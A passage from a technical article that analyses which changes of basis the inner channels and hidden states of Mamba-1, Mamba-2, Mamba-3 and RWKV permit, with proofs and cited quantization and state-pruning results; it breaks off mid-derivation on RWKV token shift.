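Each column thus has exactly one non-zero entry, in the same position for both matrices. So $M_1 = P D_1$ and $M_2 = P D_2$, where $P$ is a shared permutation and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices of scale factors, which $M_3$ undoes. Holtrup and Zuiddam (2026) list the same result for complex numbers in *Concise tensors with maximal symmetries*, in terms of tensors (arrays with several indices). There the symmetries are triples of diagonal matrices whose matching entries multiply to 1, together with a shared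 permutation.

### SiLU rules out scaling as well

SiLU acts twice in each block, once after the convolution and once on the gate. The theorem by Godfrey and colleagues already limits any nonlinear elementwise function to permutations and scalings. To see whether SiLU allows scalings, suppose $\mathrm{SiLU}(\lambda v) = \mu\,\mathrm{SiLU}(v)$ for all $v$, with $\lambda$ and $\mu$ not zero. SiLU is $v$ times the sigmoid $s(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, so for $v \neq 0$

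$$\frac{s(\lambda v)}{s(v)} = \frac{\mu}{\lambda}.$$

The right side is constant, and the left side approaches 1 as $v$ approaches zero, so $\mu = \lambda$ and $s(\lambda v) = s(v)$ everywhere. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so $\lambda = 1$. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) state the same restriction in *Interfaces and Modules*.

Doubling the input to SiLU multiplies the output by 2.41 at $v = 1$ and by 0.89 at $v = -1$, so no single later weight can correct for both.

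Scaling, however, changes the network's function less than mixing does. SiLU and GELU both approach ReLU for large inputs, and ReLU commutes with positive scaling. Godfrey and colleagues measured the difference between $\mathrm{GELU}(\lambda X)$ and $\lambda\,\mathrm{GELU}(X)$ for standard normal inputs $X$. For large $\lambda$, its root-mean-square size approaches $0.127\lambda$, about 18% of the output's size. A rescaled network would therefore compute a different function that still resembles the original.

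### Filters and step sizes that differ between channels

The convolution is linear, but it still restricts the basis because it filters each channel separately. Suppose one channel's filter copies the current token's value and another's copies the previous token's. In a rotated basis, one new channel holds the sum of these two channels. A pulse in either original channel looks the same in the sum, but the output should appear immediately for the first channel and one token later for the second, so a filter applied only to the sum cannot produce the right output for both.

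In general, let the diagonal matrix $F_j$ hold the filter weights $w_{d,j}$ of all channels for the token $j$ steps back. If we transform the input by $M$ and the output by $N$, new filters $F'_j$ have to satisfy $F'_j M = N F_j$ for all four values of $j$, or entry by entry

$$w'_{i,j}\,M_{ik} = N_{ik}\,w_{k,j}.$$

Whenever $M_{ik}$ is nonzero, old filter $k$ must be a multiple of new filter $i$. If row $i$ of $M$ mixes channels $k$ and $l$, their filters must therefore be multiples of each other, so channels with differently shaped filters cannot mix. Any channel can still be rescaled, because $M$ and $N$ can both be diagonal. Channels can also swap positions if their filters move with them.

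The step size $\Delta_d$ has a similar effect in the memory. For a given state coordinate $n$, the recurrence multiplies the stored value of channel $d$ by $\lambda_d = e^{\Delta_d A[d,n]}$. A transformed memory $Mh$ would need decays $\lambda'_i$ with $M_{ik}\lambda_k = \lambda'_i M_{ik}$. If row $i$ mixes channels $k$ and $l$, this requires $\lambda_k = \lambda_l$ at every token. With $A = -1$, a channel with a step size of 0.1 retains 61% of its content after five tokens, while one with a step size of 1 retains 0.7%. A memory that stored only their sum could not apply the right decay to each part. Rescaling a channel still preserves the recurrence, because the stored values scale with the channel's input.

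Ali and colleagues point out that only $A$ and the step size $\Delta$ distinguish one channel's memory from another's. By default, every channel starts training with the same row of $A$, so the channels' memories initially differ only through their step sizes. Gu and Dao draw the starting biases so that the step sizes lie between 0.001 and 0.1 before the input adds its contribution. The slowest state coordinate loses half its content in about 693 tokens at a step size of 0.001 and in about 7 tokens at 0.1.

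Gu and Dao's simplest design for $\Delta$ computes one number from the input and shares it across all channels. They reasoned that if a token should be ignored, every channel should ignore it. Each channel still adds its own bias before the softplus, so the step sizes differ between channels.

### What the whole block allows

| Operation | Changes of basis it allows | Changes it forbids |
|---|---|---|
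| Elementwise product | One shared permutation, separate scalings of the two factors | Any mixing of channels |
| SiLU | Permutations | Any mixing or scaling |
| Convolution | Permutations, scalings, mixing of channels with proportional filters | Mixing of channels with differently shaped filters |
| Memory with per-channel $\Delta$ | Permutations, scalings, mixing of channels with equal decays | Mixing of channels with different decays |

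For generic weights (those without exact coincidences such as duplicate channels), the inner channels of Mamba-1 can only be reordered, apart from two rescalings that don't mix channels. The first multiplies channel $d$ of $\tilde{x}$ by any non-zero number and divides its convolution filter by the same number. The second multiplies all of $y$ by a common factor, by adjusting $W_C$ and the direct weights $s_d$, and divides $W_{\text{out}}$ by that factor.

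Reordering the block's channels requires applying the same permutation to the rows of both halves of $W_{\text{in}}$, the filters and their biases, the columns of $W_B$, $W_C$ and $W_{\text{down}}$, the rows of $W_{\text{up}}$ and $A$, the entries of $\beta$ and $s$, and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$.

Gated feed-forward layers in transformers allow more rescaling, as *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows, because one can rescale each coordinate of the factor that skips the activation function. In Mamba this factor is $y$, but no weight rescales a single $y_d$, because all channels share $B$ and $C$, and SiLU fixes the scale of $x_d$. Doubling $\Delta_d$ and halving the channel's row of $A$ would double what the channel writes to its state without changing its decay, but the softplus that produces $\Delta_d$ prevents this. Doubling its output would require doubling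 the slope of its input for large values while leaving the slope unchanged for very negative ones. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *MambaQuant*, encountered these limits when they tried to even out channel sizes for quantization, and they modified SiLU to get around one of them.

The SiLU after the convolution is enough by itself to fix the axes, so the inner channels would have a privileged basis even without Mamba's gate. This SiLU prevents both mixing and scaling whatever the weights are, and the path from there to $W_{\text{out}}$ contains no full matrix that could introduce a new basis. For generic weights, the gate would still prevent mixing if we removed both SiLUs, and either the convolution or the step sizes would prevent it if we removed the gate too. The convolution is the weakest of these constraints because each filter has only four weights, so some pairs among the 1536 channels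 probably have nearly proportional filters.

The proofs so far let every vector take any value, but the block computes the 1536 coordinates of $z$ from the 768 of $u$. A transformation would only have to work on the part of the space that $z$ can reach. This does not bring mixing back if no two rows of the gate's weight matrix are parallel. Call these rows $w_k$. A new gate channel that mixed several old ones would need a weight vector $w'$ with

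$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w' \cdot u) = \sum_k m_k\,\mathrm{SiLU}(w_k \cdot u).$$

If at least two of the $m_k$ are non-zero, one of the corresponding vectors, say $w_1$, is not parallel to $w'$. For every other term in the equation, we can differentiate both sides along a direction perpendicular to that term's weight vector but not to $w_1$. Each step removes a term, until only a high derivative of $\mathrm{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot u)$ remains. This derivative must be zero everywhere, which would make SiLU a polynomial, and it isn't one.

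Some symmetries exist only for special weights, and Kozyra and Bronstein call these accidental symmetries. For example, if two hidden units are identical, outgoing weight can be shifted from one to the other as long as the sum stays the same. Reordering channels works for all weights because every channel follows the same rules. An architecture can remove this symmetry too. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) proves that multiplying $x$ elementwise by the sigmoid of $Fx$, where $F$ is a fixed random matrix, gives a function with no permutation symmetry.

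None of this shows that trained features align with single channels. Godfrey and colleagues checked whether separately trained networks match after their neurons are reordered, as McCann did for the residual stream. They used small image classifiers with ReLU, connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and allowing only a permutation with positive scalings in between. Accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. An unrestricted linear connection caused almost no loss of accuracy, so the neurons matched in part but were not simply reordered copies.

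### Is a gate without an activation function "only" bilinear?

The elementwise product is bilinear because multiplication is linear in each factor. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) shows that linear operations and arrays with three indices are enough to express a layer that multiplies two linear functions of its input. Such an array can be written in any basis, so a gate without SiLU might seem to have no privileged basis.

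Multiplying two vectors $a$ and $b$ elementwise does not create a privileged basis if the next step adds up all the products with a single set of weights. The result is $\sum_d p_d\,a_d\,b_d$, and for any invertible transformation of $a$ there is one of $b$ that leaves the sum unchanged. Queries and keys have no privileged basis because an attention score is a sum of this kind.

Mamba's $W_{\text{out}}$, however, computes 768 different sums of the same products, and two are already enough to fix the axes. Let the diagonal matrices $D_p$ and $D_q$ hold the weights $p_d$ and $q_d$ of two such sums, all non-zero. If $M$ transforms $a$ and $N$ transforms $b$, the new weights must satisfy

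$$M^{\top} D'_p N = D_p, \qquad M^{\top} D'_q N = D_q .$$

Multiplying the first equation by the inverse of the second eliminates $N$:

$$M^{\top}\big(D'_p D_q'^{-1}\big)(M^{\top})^{-1} = D_p D_q^{-1}.$$

The columns of $M^{\top}$ are therefore eigenvectors of the diagonal matrix on the right, whose entries are the ratios $p_d/q_d$. If these ratios all differ, its only eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes, so $M$ can only permute and scale. This argument also closes a gap in the earlier proof, which assumed that the next matrix recovers every product separately. $W_{\text{out}}$ cannot do that because it has only half as many rows as there are channels.

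A bilinear layer thus has a privileged basis, its neurons, but researchers don't have to use it. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes how to sum all neurons' contributions to a chosen output direction into a single matrix of interactions between inputs. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) decompose such layers into eigenvectors instead of reading individual neurons, with promising first results on handwritten digits and small language models. These eigenvectors may be easier to interpret than the neurons.

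### Gates that barely move

The proofs only establish whether a symmetry is exact. If each channel's gate stayed at almost the same value on every token, $W_{\text{out}}$ could absorb these constants, and the gate would hardly restrict the basis in practice.

We can estimate how much it would restrict it. Take two channels with gates $g_1$ and $g_2$ and rotate them by 45 degrees. In the new axes, the gate is the matrix

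$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} g_1+g_2 & g_2-g_1 \\ g_2-g_1 & g_1+g_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An elementwise gate can reproduce the diagonal entries but not the two off-diagonal ones. If the gates are 1.01 and 0.99 on some token after $W_{\text{out}}$ has absorbed their averages, omitting the off-diagonal entries causes a 1% error. The error depends on the difference between the gates, so two gates that vary in proportion to each other would allow mixing, however much they vary.

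The objection therefore holds for the gate alone, but it doesn't show that the inner channels can be mixed freely, because the SiLU after the convolution acts on each channel whether or not the gate varies. SiLU is close to $v$ for large positive inputs and close to $v/2$ near zero, so it would be nearly linear for a channel whose inputs always stayed in one of these ranges. Two channels could be mixed with little error only if they had nearly linear SiLUs, similar filters, similar step sizes and gates that vary together.

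Gu and Dao's experiments provide indirect evidence that trained gates vary. On a task that requires copying tokens from random positions, a network with a fixed recurrence and no gates reached 18.3% accuracy, while Mamba's gated block with the same recurrence reached 56.4%. Constant gates could not have contributed to this gain, but the whole block design differs between the two networks, so the gate may not account for all of it. With Mamba's input-dependent memory, accuracy was 97.0% without gates and 99.8% with them, so the gate had little room to improve accuracy on this task.

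These scores come from small models on a synthetic task and do not measure the gates themselves. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) describes the interaction between the input-dependent memory, the convolution and the gate as largely unclear. A direct test would record $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_d)$ for every channel of a trained language model over a large body of text, then compare how much each gate varies around its average and how strongly the gates correlate with one another.

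## Diagonal and scalar decay in the hidden state

The block applies only linear operations to the state coordinates before summing them into a channel's output, so the arguments about SiLU and the gate do not carry over directly. Whether the state has a privileged basis depends on how fast its coordinates decay and on how the block computes $B$ and $C$, both of which differ between Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

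### A fixed linear memory can use any axes

Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the same at every token:

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t .$$

An input then affects the output $k$ tokens later with weight $CA^kB$, and Gu and Dao write the whole model as a convolution with these weights. Take any invertible matrix $T$ and replace $A$ with $TAT^{-1}$, $B$ with $TB$, and $C$ with $CT^{-1}$. The weights stay the same, because

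$$(CT^{-1})\,(TAT^{-1})^k\,(TB) = CA^kB .$$

The model now stores $Th$ instead of $h$, but its outputs are unchanged. If $A$ has a full set of eigenvectors, we can choose $T$ to make them the axes, and the matrix becomes diagonal, though its entries may be complex. A diagonal matrix is therefore one way to represent a memory that could equally well use other axes.

For example, let a memory have two coordinates with decays 0.9 and 0.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the diagonal matrix into

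$$R\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}R^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each new coordinate keeps 70% of its own content and receives 20% of the other's. If both decays are 0.9, the rotation does not change the matrix.

The rotated memory does the same job as the original, and a program that stores a full matrix can hold either version. A program that stores only the diagonal has no place for the two off-diagonal entries of 0.2, so no setting of its weights gives the rotated memory. The original axes are therefore privileged under the architectural definition, but the restriction is weaker than the one ReLU imposes. A full matrix in the recurrence would compensate for the rotation, whereas no linear map before or after a ReLU can do so.

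The eigenvectors are also distinctive regardless of how a program stores the matrix. Content along an eigenvector fades without leaking into other directions, and anyone could recover the eigenvectors from the rotated matrix alone. When two decays are equal, the two coordinate directions can't be recovered, because every combination of them fades in the same way.

Control engineers often prefer axes that generally differ from the eigenvectors. Balanced truncation, a standard method for shrinking a linear system, ranks directions by how strongly the input drives them and how strongly the output depends on them. But Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, points out that the method's guarantees apply to systems with constant parameters, while Mamba's $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ change at every token.

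### Mamba-1 has a decay for every state coordinate

In Mamba-1, a change of basis must use the same matrix $T$ for every inner channel. Suppose we store $T_d\,h[d]$ instead of $h[d]$ for channel $d$. To keep the output the same, the block must write to this channel with $T_d B$ instead of $B$. All channels share one $B$, so $T_d B$ must be the same vector for every channel. Because $B$ takes values throughout its 16-dimensional space as the text changes, this is possible only if all the $T_d$ are equal.

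Let $\Lambda_d$ be the diagonal matrix of channel $d$'s 16 decays, and let $\Lambda'_d$ hold the decays after the change. The recurrence requires

$$T\,\Lambda_d = \Lambda'_d\,T \quad \text{for every channel } d \text{ and every token.}$$

If the decays keep their values, $T$ must commute with every channel's decays. As with mixing inner channels, a row of $T$ can combine state coordinates $k$ and $l$ only if their decays are equal. All state coordinates of a channel share the step size $\Delta_d$, so equal decays require $A[d,k] = A[d,l]$. $T$ therefore cannot combine the two coordinates if these values differ in even one of a small model's 1536 channels.

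If the decays are distinct, the only changes of basis that keep the recurrence diagonal are reordering and rescaling the state coordinates. We can multiply row $n$ of $W_B$ by any non-zero number $c$ and divide row $n$ of $W_C$ by $c$. This multiplies state coordinate $n$ by $c$ in every channel and changes no output. In Mamba-1, the sign of a state coordinate is therefore arbitrary, and its raw size relative to another coordinate gives no information about the function the model computes.

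In practice, the decays restrict the basis more when they are further apart. Under Gu and Dao's default starting values, $-1$ to $-16$, the slowest coordinate loses half its content in the time the next slowest loses three quarters, so mixing the two would seriously damage the memory. But when the coordinate that starts at $-15$ has lost half its content, the one that starts at $-16$ has lost 52%, so the fastest coordinates are almost interchangeable at the start of training.

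### Mamba-2 has one decay for a whole head

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified this recurrence to make Mamba-2 faster. Mamba-2 groups its inner channels into heads of typically 64 or 128, and at each token a head multiplies everything it has stored by a single number $a_t$. With the step size folded into $B_t$, the update of a head's memory is

$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t^{\top},$$

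where $h_t$ is a table with one row per state coordinate and one column per channel. The simpler form lets graphics processors use their fast matrix-multiplication units, and the number of state coordinates could therefore grow, from 16 in Mamba-1 to 128 in the released Mamba-2 models.

A single number commutes with every matrix, since $T a_t T^{-1} = a_t$. The decay in Mamba-2 therefore forbids no change of basis for the state, not even stretching or shearing. An input at token $s$ reaches the output at token $t$ with weight

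$$a_t\,a_{t-1}\cdots a_{s+1}\;C_t^{\top}B_s ,$$

which involves the state coordinates only through a dot product. Dao and Gu identify $C$ with the queries of attention and $B$ with the keys. If $B$ and $C$ came straight from linear maps, the state of Mamba-2 would lack a privileged basis for the same reason that queries and keys do.

$B$ and $C$ are nonlinear functions of the layer's input. In the Mamba-2 code of vLLM, a program for running language models, one projection produces $x$, $B$ and $C$ together. A short convolution and an activation function then act on each coordinate separately, before the code splits the result into three parts. Dao and Gu confirm that applying SiLU to $B$ and $C$ is the default. Any change of basis for the state must therefore commute with SiLU, and only permutations do.

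Mamba-2 allows fewer changes of basis in its state than Mamba-1 does, although its recurrence alone would allow more. Unlike Mamba-1, it does not allow rescaling a coordinate or flipping its sign. Mamba-2 applies SiLU to $B$ and $C$. Because SiLU never falls below about $-0.28$, any entry of large magnitude is positive, and a rotation would not preserve this.

The state coordinates are privileged in both models, but for different reasons. In Mamba-1, each coordinate decays at its own rate. In Mamba-2, all the coordinates in a head decay at the same rate, so only whole heads can differ in whether they keep long-term information or just the last few words. The processing of $B$ and $C$ before the state update distinguishes the coordinates within a head.

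Mamba-2 hardly seems to need the activation function on $B$ and $C$, the part of this processing that fixes the axes most firmly. In Dao and Gu's comparison, a model with no activation there reached a perplexity of 11.58, against 11.66 with SiLU. They kept SiLU to follow Mamba-1 but suggest that removing it may be simpler. A model without the activation could still have a privileged basis if the convolution stayed, because coordinates with differently shaped filters cannot mix. If both were removed, the architecture would treat all directions in the state alike.

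The scalar decay also removes one obstacle to mixing inner channels, because all channels in a head share the same decay. Their basis remains privileged because SiLU still acts on $x$ and the gate still acts on the output.

With extra computation, Mamba-2's state can be stored in any basis by multiplying both $B_t$ and $C_t$ by the same rotation after the activation function. The outputs stay the same, but the weights cannot absorb the rotation, so this is not a function-preserving change of basis in the sense used here. The same method fails in Mamba-1 because a rotated state would need a full decay matrix in every channel.

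### Rotating states and states with selective erasure

Newer recurrences do more to the old state than shrink it. In Mamba-3, which Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, introduced, each head has a scalar decay but also rotates its state coordinates in pairs, by angles that depend on the current token:

$$h_t = a_t\,R_t\,h_{t-1} + \text{input}, \qquad R_t = \text{one } 2\times 2 \text{ rotation per pair.}$$

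A rotating state can track parity, or whether a sequence has contained an even or odd number of 1s. The model rotates a pair of state coordinates by 180 degrees at each 1 and leaves the pair unchanged at each 0. Mamba-2 cannot do this because its decays are positive, so they never flip a sign. On Lahoti and colleagues' parity test, Mamba-3 scored 100% and Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, on a scale where guessing scores about zero.

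Rotations in the same plane commute, so rotating the axes within a pair of coordinates does not change Mamba-3's recurrence. Mixing coordinates from different pairs does change it, unless the pairs always rotate by the same angle. The recurrence therefore picks out specific planes, but no specific axes within them.

Whether the axes are fixed also depends on how $B$ and $C$ are processed. In Mamba-3, Lahoti and colleagues dropped the short convolution and its activation function, which fix the axes in Mamba-2. At 440 million parameters, Mamba-3 reached a perplexity of 15.72, and adding the convolution back made it slightly worse, at 15.85. Mamba-3 instead normalizes $B$ and $C$ by their root-mean-square size and adds a learned bias to each coordinate. The biases do not restrict the basis, because one can rotate them along with $B$ and $C$. But if the normalization has a learned gain for each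 coordinate, unequal gains within a pair fix that pair's axes, because no weight matrix follows to absorb them.

Mamba-3's implementation is another reason to be cautious about interpreting single numbers in its state. Rotating the whole state at every token would be slow, so the program applies the accumulated rotations to $B$ and $C$ instead. Lahoti and colleagues prove that this gives the same outputs. But the stored state differs from the one in the formula above by a rotation that changes from token to token, so two correct programs for the same model could hold different numbers in the same state coordinate.

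Models built on the delta rule, such as Gated DeltaNet, partly erase what they stored under a key before writing something new under it. GoombaLab's blog post *Mamba-3 Part 2* describes these models' transition matrices as the identity plus a low-rank matrix. In the basic version, a key $k$ and a strength $\beta$ give the matrix $I - \beta kk^{\top}$. Rotating the state by $R$ changes this to $I - \beta(Rk)(Rk)^{\top}$, which is the same operation with a rotated key. The direction of erasure depends on the token and need not lie along an axis, so the basic delta rule gives the state no privileged basis. A convolution or activation function on the keys could still provide one.

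| Model | What happens to the old state | Changes of basis the recurrence allows | What is left after the constraints on $B$ and $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | Each coordinate decays at its own rate | Reordering, rescaling | Reordering, rescaling |
| Mamba-2 | The whole head decays at one rate | Any invertible matrix | Reordering |
| Mamba-3 | The whole head decays at one rate and each pair rotates | Reordering pairs; rotating, reflecting or stretching a pair | Reordering pairs; rotating or reflecting a pair, unless unequal gains fix its axes |
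| Basic delta rule | The model erases along the current key | Any rotation | Depends on how the model computes its keys |

### Large rows and columns in the state of Mamba-2

The table describes what the equations permit, not what a trained model does. *Q-Mamba* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plotted the absolute values in the state of a trained Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters. Some columns were much larger than the rest, meaning that certain channels held large values in every state coordinate. Some rows were also large, so certain state coordinates held large values across all channels. A random rotation would spread these values across other rows and columns, so the plots are an observation of alignment with the coordinate axes.

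The pattern's shape comes from how Mamba-2 writes to its memory. Each update adds the product $B_n x_p$ to the entry in row $n$ and column $p$. If one entry of $B$ is usually ten times as large as the others, its row grows about ten times as large in every column, and the shared decay does not even this out. Chen and colleagues traced the large rows to $B$ and the large columns to $x$.

They also proved a theorem about it. Suppose that the block's input $u$ is Gaussian with independent coordinates of equal variance, that the decay is constant, and that $B$ and $x$ are linear functions of $u$. The variance of the state then factorizes approximately:

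$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h[n,p]\big) \;\propto\; \|w_n\|^2\,\|v_p\|^2 ,$$

where $w_n$ is the weight vector that produces $B_n$ and $v_p$ is the one that produces $x_p$. The factorization is approximate because the variance of a single product $B_n x_p$, for inputs of unit variance, is

$$\|w_n\|^2\,\|v_p\|^2 + (w_n \cdot v_p)^2 ,$$

and the proof assumes that the second term is small. Since that term can never exceed the first, dropping it makes the variance too small by at most a factor of two.

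The other assumptions are more limiting. The theorem leaves out the convolution and SiLU, and real inputs are unlikely to be Gaussian with equal variances when a few channels of the residual stream are far larger than the rest. It also leaves out the operations that give Mamba-2's state a privileged basis. In the theorem's linear model, rotating the state until all the vectors $w_n$ had the same length would remove the large rows without changing the output. The theorem therefore shows how unequal weights lead to unequal rows, but it can't explain why training produces unequal weights along these particular axes. SiLU, the convolution and Adam are possible causes that Chen and colleagues did not test.

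Chen and colleagues aimed to store the state in 4 bits, and their results show how strongly both kinds of outlier affect rounding. Without quantization, the 370-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 14.16 on WikiText-2. Perplexity rose to 3364.58 with a separate 4-bit scale for each channel, and to 947.88 with a separate scale for each state coordinate. With both, where each entry is divided by the product of its channel scale and state scale, it was 25.73. Neither kind of scale works alone because a scale for one column cannot correct for a large row that crosses it.

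On Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, the full method reached perplexities of 12.99 on WikiText-2 and 16.90 on C4, a collection of web text. The baseline, with one scale per channel, did worse even with 6-bit states, at 21.18 and 29.86. Both quantized models also had 8-bit weights and activations. The unquantized model scored 9.06 and 11.95. Part of the gain comes from retraining about 2% of the parameters after quantizing the state. In the 370-million-parameter model, however, retraining lowered perplexity only from 25.73 to 21.92, so most of the gain came from the two sets of scales. For 8-bit states, Chen and colleagues used the two sets of scales without retraining, and the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 10.36 on WikiText-2, against 10.42 for the baseline. This suggests that the outliers matter mainly when there are few levels to round to.

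### Which state coordinates matter for a given text

A large stored value has little effect if $C$ barely reads it. Bhattacharya therefore measured what each state coordinate contributes to its channel's output after the gate:

$$m_n = \mathrm{SiLU}(z_d)\;C_n\,h[d,n] .$$

The products $C_n h[d,n]$ and the direct contribution from the input add up exactly to the channel's output $o_d$. These products don't depend on the arbitrary scale of Mamba-1's state coordinates, because a rescaling that doubles $h[d,n]$ also halves $C_n$.

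The sum would be exact in any basis because the readout is a dot product. With a diagonal recurrence, no state coordinate feeds into another, so leaving out $m_n$ has the same effect on the layer's output as deleting coordinate $n$ from the memory. In Mamba-2, the scalar decay makes this true for any choice of axes. The decomposition is therefore useful in both models, but its exactness in Mamba-2 is not evidence that the coordinates are the right units. In Mamba-2, the decomposition also holds only up to the block's final normalization, which makes the effect of each contribution depend on the others.

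Contributions can cancel, so leaving out more coordinates sometimes causes less error. If two coordinates contribute 3 and $-2$, leaving out the larger one causes a squared error of 9, while leaving out both causes an error of only 1. For each channel and stretch of text, Bhattacharya stored the summed products of every pair of contributions, which give the exact error of dropping any set of coordinates. The computed errors matched those measured in the running layers to about one part in a million, across 4,464 combinations of model, layer, text and number of coordinates kept.

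Bhattacharya then tested whether the same coordinates matter on every text, using 1024-token windows of English prose, code and technical writing. One method kept a fixed half of each channel's state coordinates, chosen for their average contribution on other windows. The other kept the half that contributed most in the current window. In the most affected layer of each model, the second method's error was only 44% to 57% of the first's. This held for Mamba-1 models from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and Mamba-2. But in the last layers of the smaller Mamba-1 models, the two methods did about equally well.

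A coordinate's importance thus changes with the input, but the set of most important coordinates changes less than one might expect from these errors. Bhattacharya reports the overlap between these sets as a distance, which we can convert into counts. In the 130-million-parameter model, texts from different domains share on average about 6.6 of the top 8 coordinates in a typical layer, compared with about 7 for two halves of the same window and 4 for random sets. The overlap was lower between domains than within a domain in all 368 layers of the eight models, but the difference was modest and, in the pilot study, fell short of the threshold Bhattacharya had set in advance.

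To find the cause, Bhattacharya froze one input-dependent quantity at a time at its average value and repeated the comparison. The table gives the error of the choice made for each window divided by the error of the fixed choice, so a value of 1 means that choosing separately for each window brings no benefit.

| Frozen at its average | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
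| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| $B$ | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| $C$ | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $\Delta$ | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The figures for Mamba-1 are medians over four middle layers where the effect is strong, and those for Mamba-2 are medians over all layers. Freezing $B$ removes most of the effect, and freezing $\Delta$ removes almost none. This makes sense because each channel has only one step size, which scales its writes to all state coordinates equally, so only $B$ can direct an input to some coordinates rather than others.

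In Mamba-1, the decays make the axes special but do not determine which axes the model uses for a given text. The slowest coordinates contribute the most on average, but they also move in and out of the top half most often. Bhattacharya attributes this to their long memory, since the value of a slow coordinate depends on everything written to it over many tokens.

Removing coordinates from the running model shows that they are far from interchangeable. The 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 had a perplexity of 12.38 with its full state, 14.16 with only the fixed half, and 127 with only a random half. In the 790-million-parameter model, keeping only the fixed half lowered accuracy on LAMBADA from 63% to 41% but hardly affected two question-answering tasks that need little long-range memory.

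These comparisons are between coordinates and include no other directions, so they do not establish observed alignment. For Mamba-2, one could rotate $B$ and $C$ at random after the activation function and check whether the contributions become more evenly spread. Bhattacharya does not report such a test.

Using the scored text to choose coordinates also overstates how well a researcher could predict which ones will matter. When Bhattacharya chose them on the first half of each window and measured perplexity on the second half, the 130-million-parameter model scored 11.69, compared with 12.19 for the fixed choice and 10.37 for the full state. Choosing in advance achieved only a quarter of the improvement possible when using the scored text, because the set of important coordinates changes within a few hundred tokens.

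## Token shift, decay and gating in RWKV

Mamba always applies a full matrix between the residual stream and the operations that act on each coordinate separately. RWKV also has elementwise gates and a memory whose contents decay at different rates, but some of its elementwise operations act directly on the coordinates of the residual stream. A general rotation of the stream therefore changes what RWKV computes, and no setting of its weights can compensate.

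### Two sub-blocks and four versions

Each RWKV block has two sub-blocks, which read the residual stream through a normalization and add their outputs back to it. *A Survey of RWKV* (2024) compares the first, time mixing, to self-attention because it moves information between tokens. The second, channel mixing, combines the features within each token and replaces the MLP block. Time mixing computes a key $k$, a value $v$ and a receptance $r$, which corresponds to a query in attention. It writes the value to memory under the key and uses the receptance to read the memory.

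The versions differ mainly in how they update this memory. In the table, $*$ stands for elementwise multiplication.

| Version | Memory update | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 | $s_t = e^{-w} * s_{t-1} + e^{k_t} * v_t$ | A fixed decay for each channel |
| RWKV-5 | $S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(w) + v_t k_t^{\top}$ | A matrix of memory for each head |
| RWKV-6 | $S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(w_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}$ | A decay that depends on the input |
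| RWKV-7 | $S_t = S_{t-1}\big(\mathrm{diag}(w_t) - \hat\kappa_t (a_t * \hat\kappa_t)^{\top}\big) + v_t \tilde k_t^{\top}$ | Selective removal of old content |

RWKV-4 also keeps a running total of the weights $e^{k_t}$ and divides by it, so each channel outputs a weighted average of its own past values. From version 5 on, each head has a matrix $S$ with one row per value coordinate and one column per key coordinate. The released RWKV-7 models make this matrix 64 × 64, so the smallest model, with 768 residual coordinates, stores 12 of them in every layer.

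*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalized the delta rule so that the model erases under one key, $\hat\kappa_t$, and writes under another, $\tilde k_t$. The vector $a_t$ sets how much to remove for each key coordinate.

The transition is therefore no longer diagonal. Suppose a head had only two key coordinates, with decays and removal rates close to 1, and the removal key were $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The old state would then be multiplied by approximately

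$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which replaces both columns with their average. In Mamba-1, by contrast, content never moves from one state coordinate to another.

### Token shift acts on the residual stream itself

Before any matrix acts, both sub-blocks blend the normalized residual vector $x_t$ with that of the previous token, $x_{t-1}$. For the key, in the notation of version 7, this gives

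$$k_t = W\big((1-\mu) * x_t + \mu * x_{t-1}\big).$$

In this operation, called token shift, the vector $\mu$ holds one learned mixing weight for each residual coordinate. If $\mu_i = 0$, the key depends on coordinate $i$ only through its current value, and if $\mu_i = 1$, only through its previous value. The original paper, *RWKV* (2023), gives each use of token shift its own mixing vector, with three for time mixing and two for channel mixing. Version 7 has six for time mixing and one for channel mixing. *HART* (2026), a time-series model that reuses the RWKV-7 block, keeps token shift in the same place, after the normalization and before each sub-block.

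Peng and colleagues describe token shift as a kind of short convolution and compare it to Mamba's. But token shift comes before $W$, while Mamba's convolution comes after $W_{\text{in}}$ and so restricts only the inner channels.

To see which rotations survive, let $M$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $\mu_i$, so that $k_t = W(I-M)\,x_t + WM\,x_{t-1}$. Suppose the stream carries $Qx$ instead of $x$, where $Q$ is a rotation, and we look for new weights $W'$ and $\mu'$ that leave every key unchanged. Since $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ can vary independently, both terms have to match:

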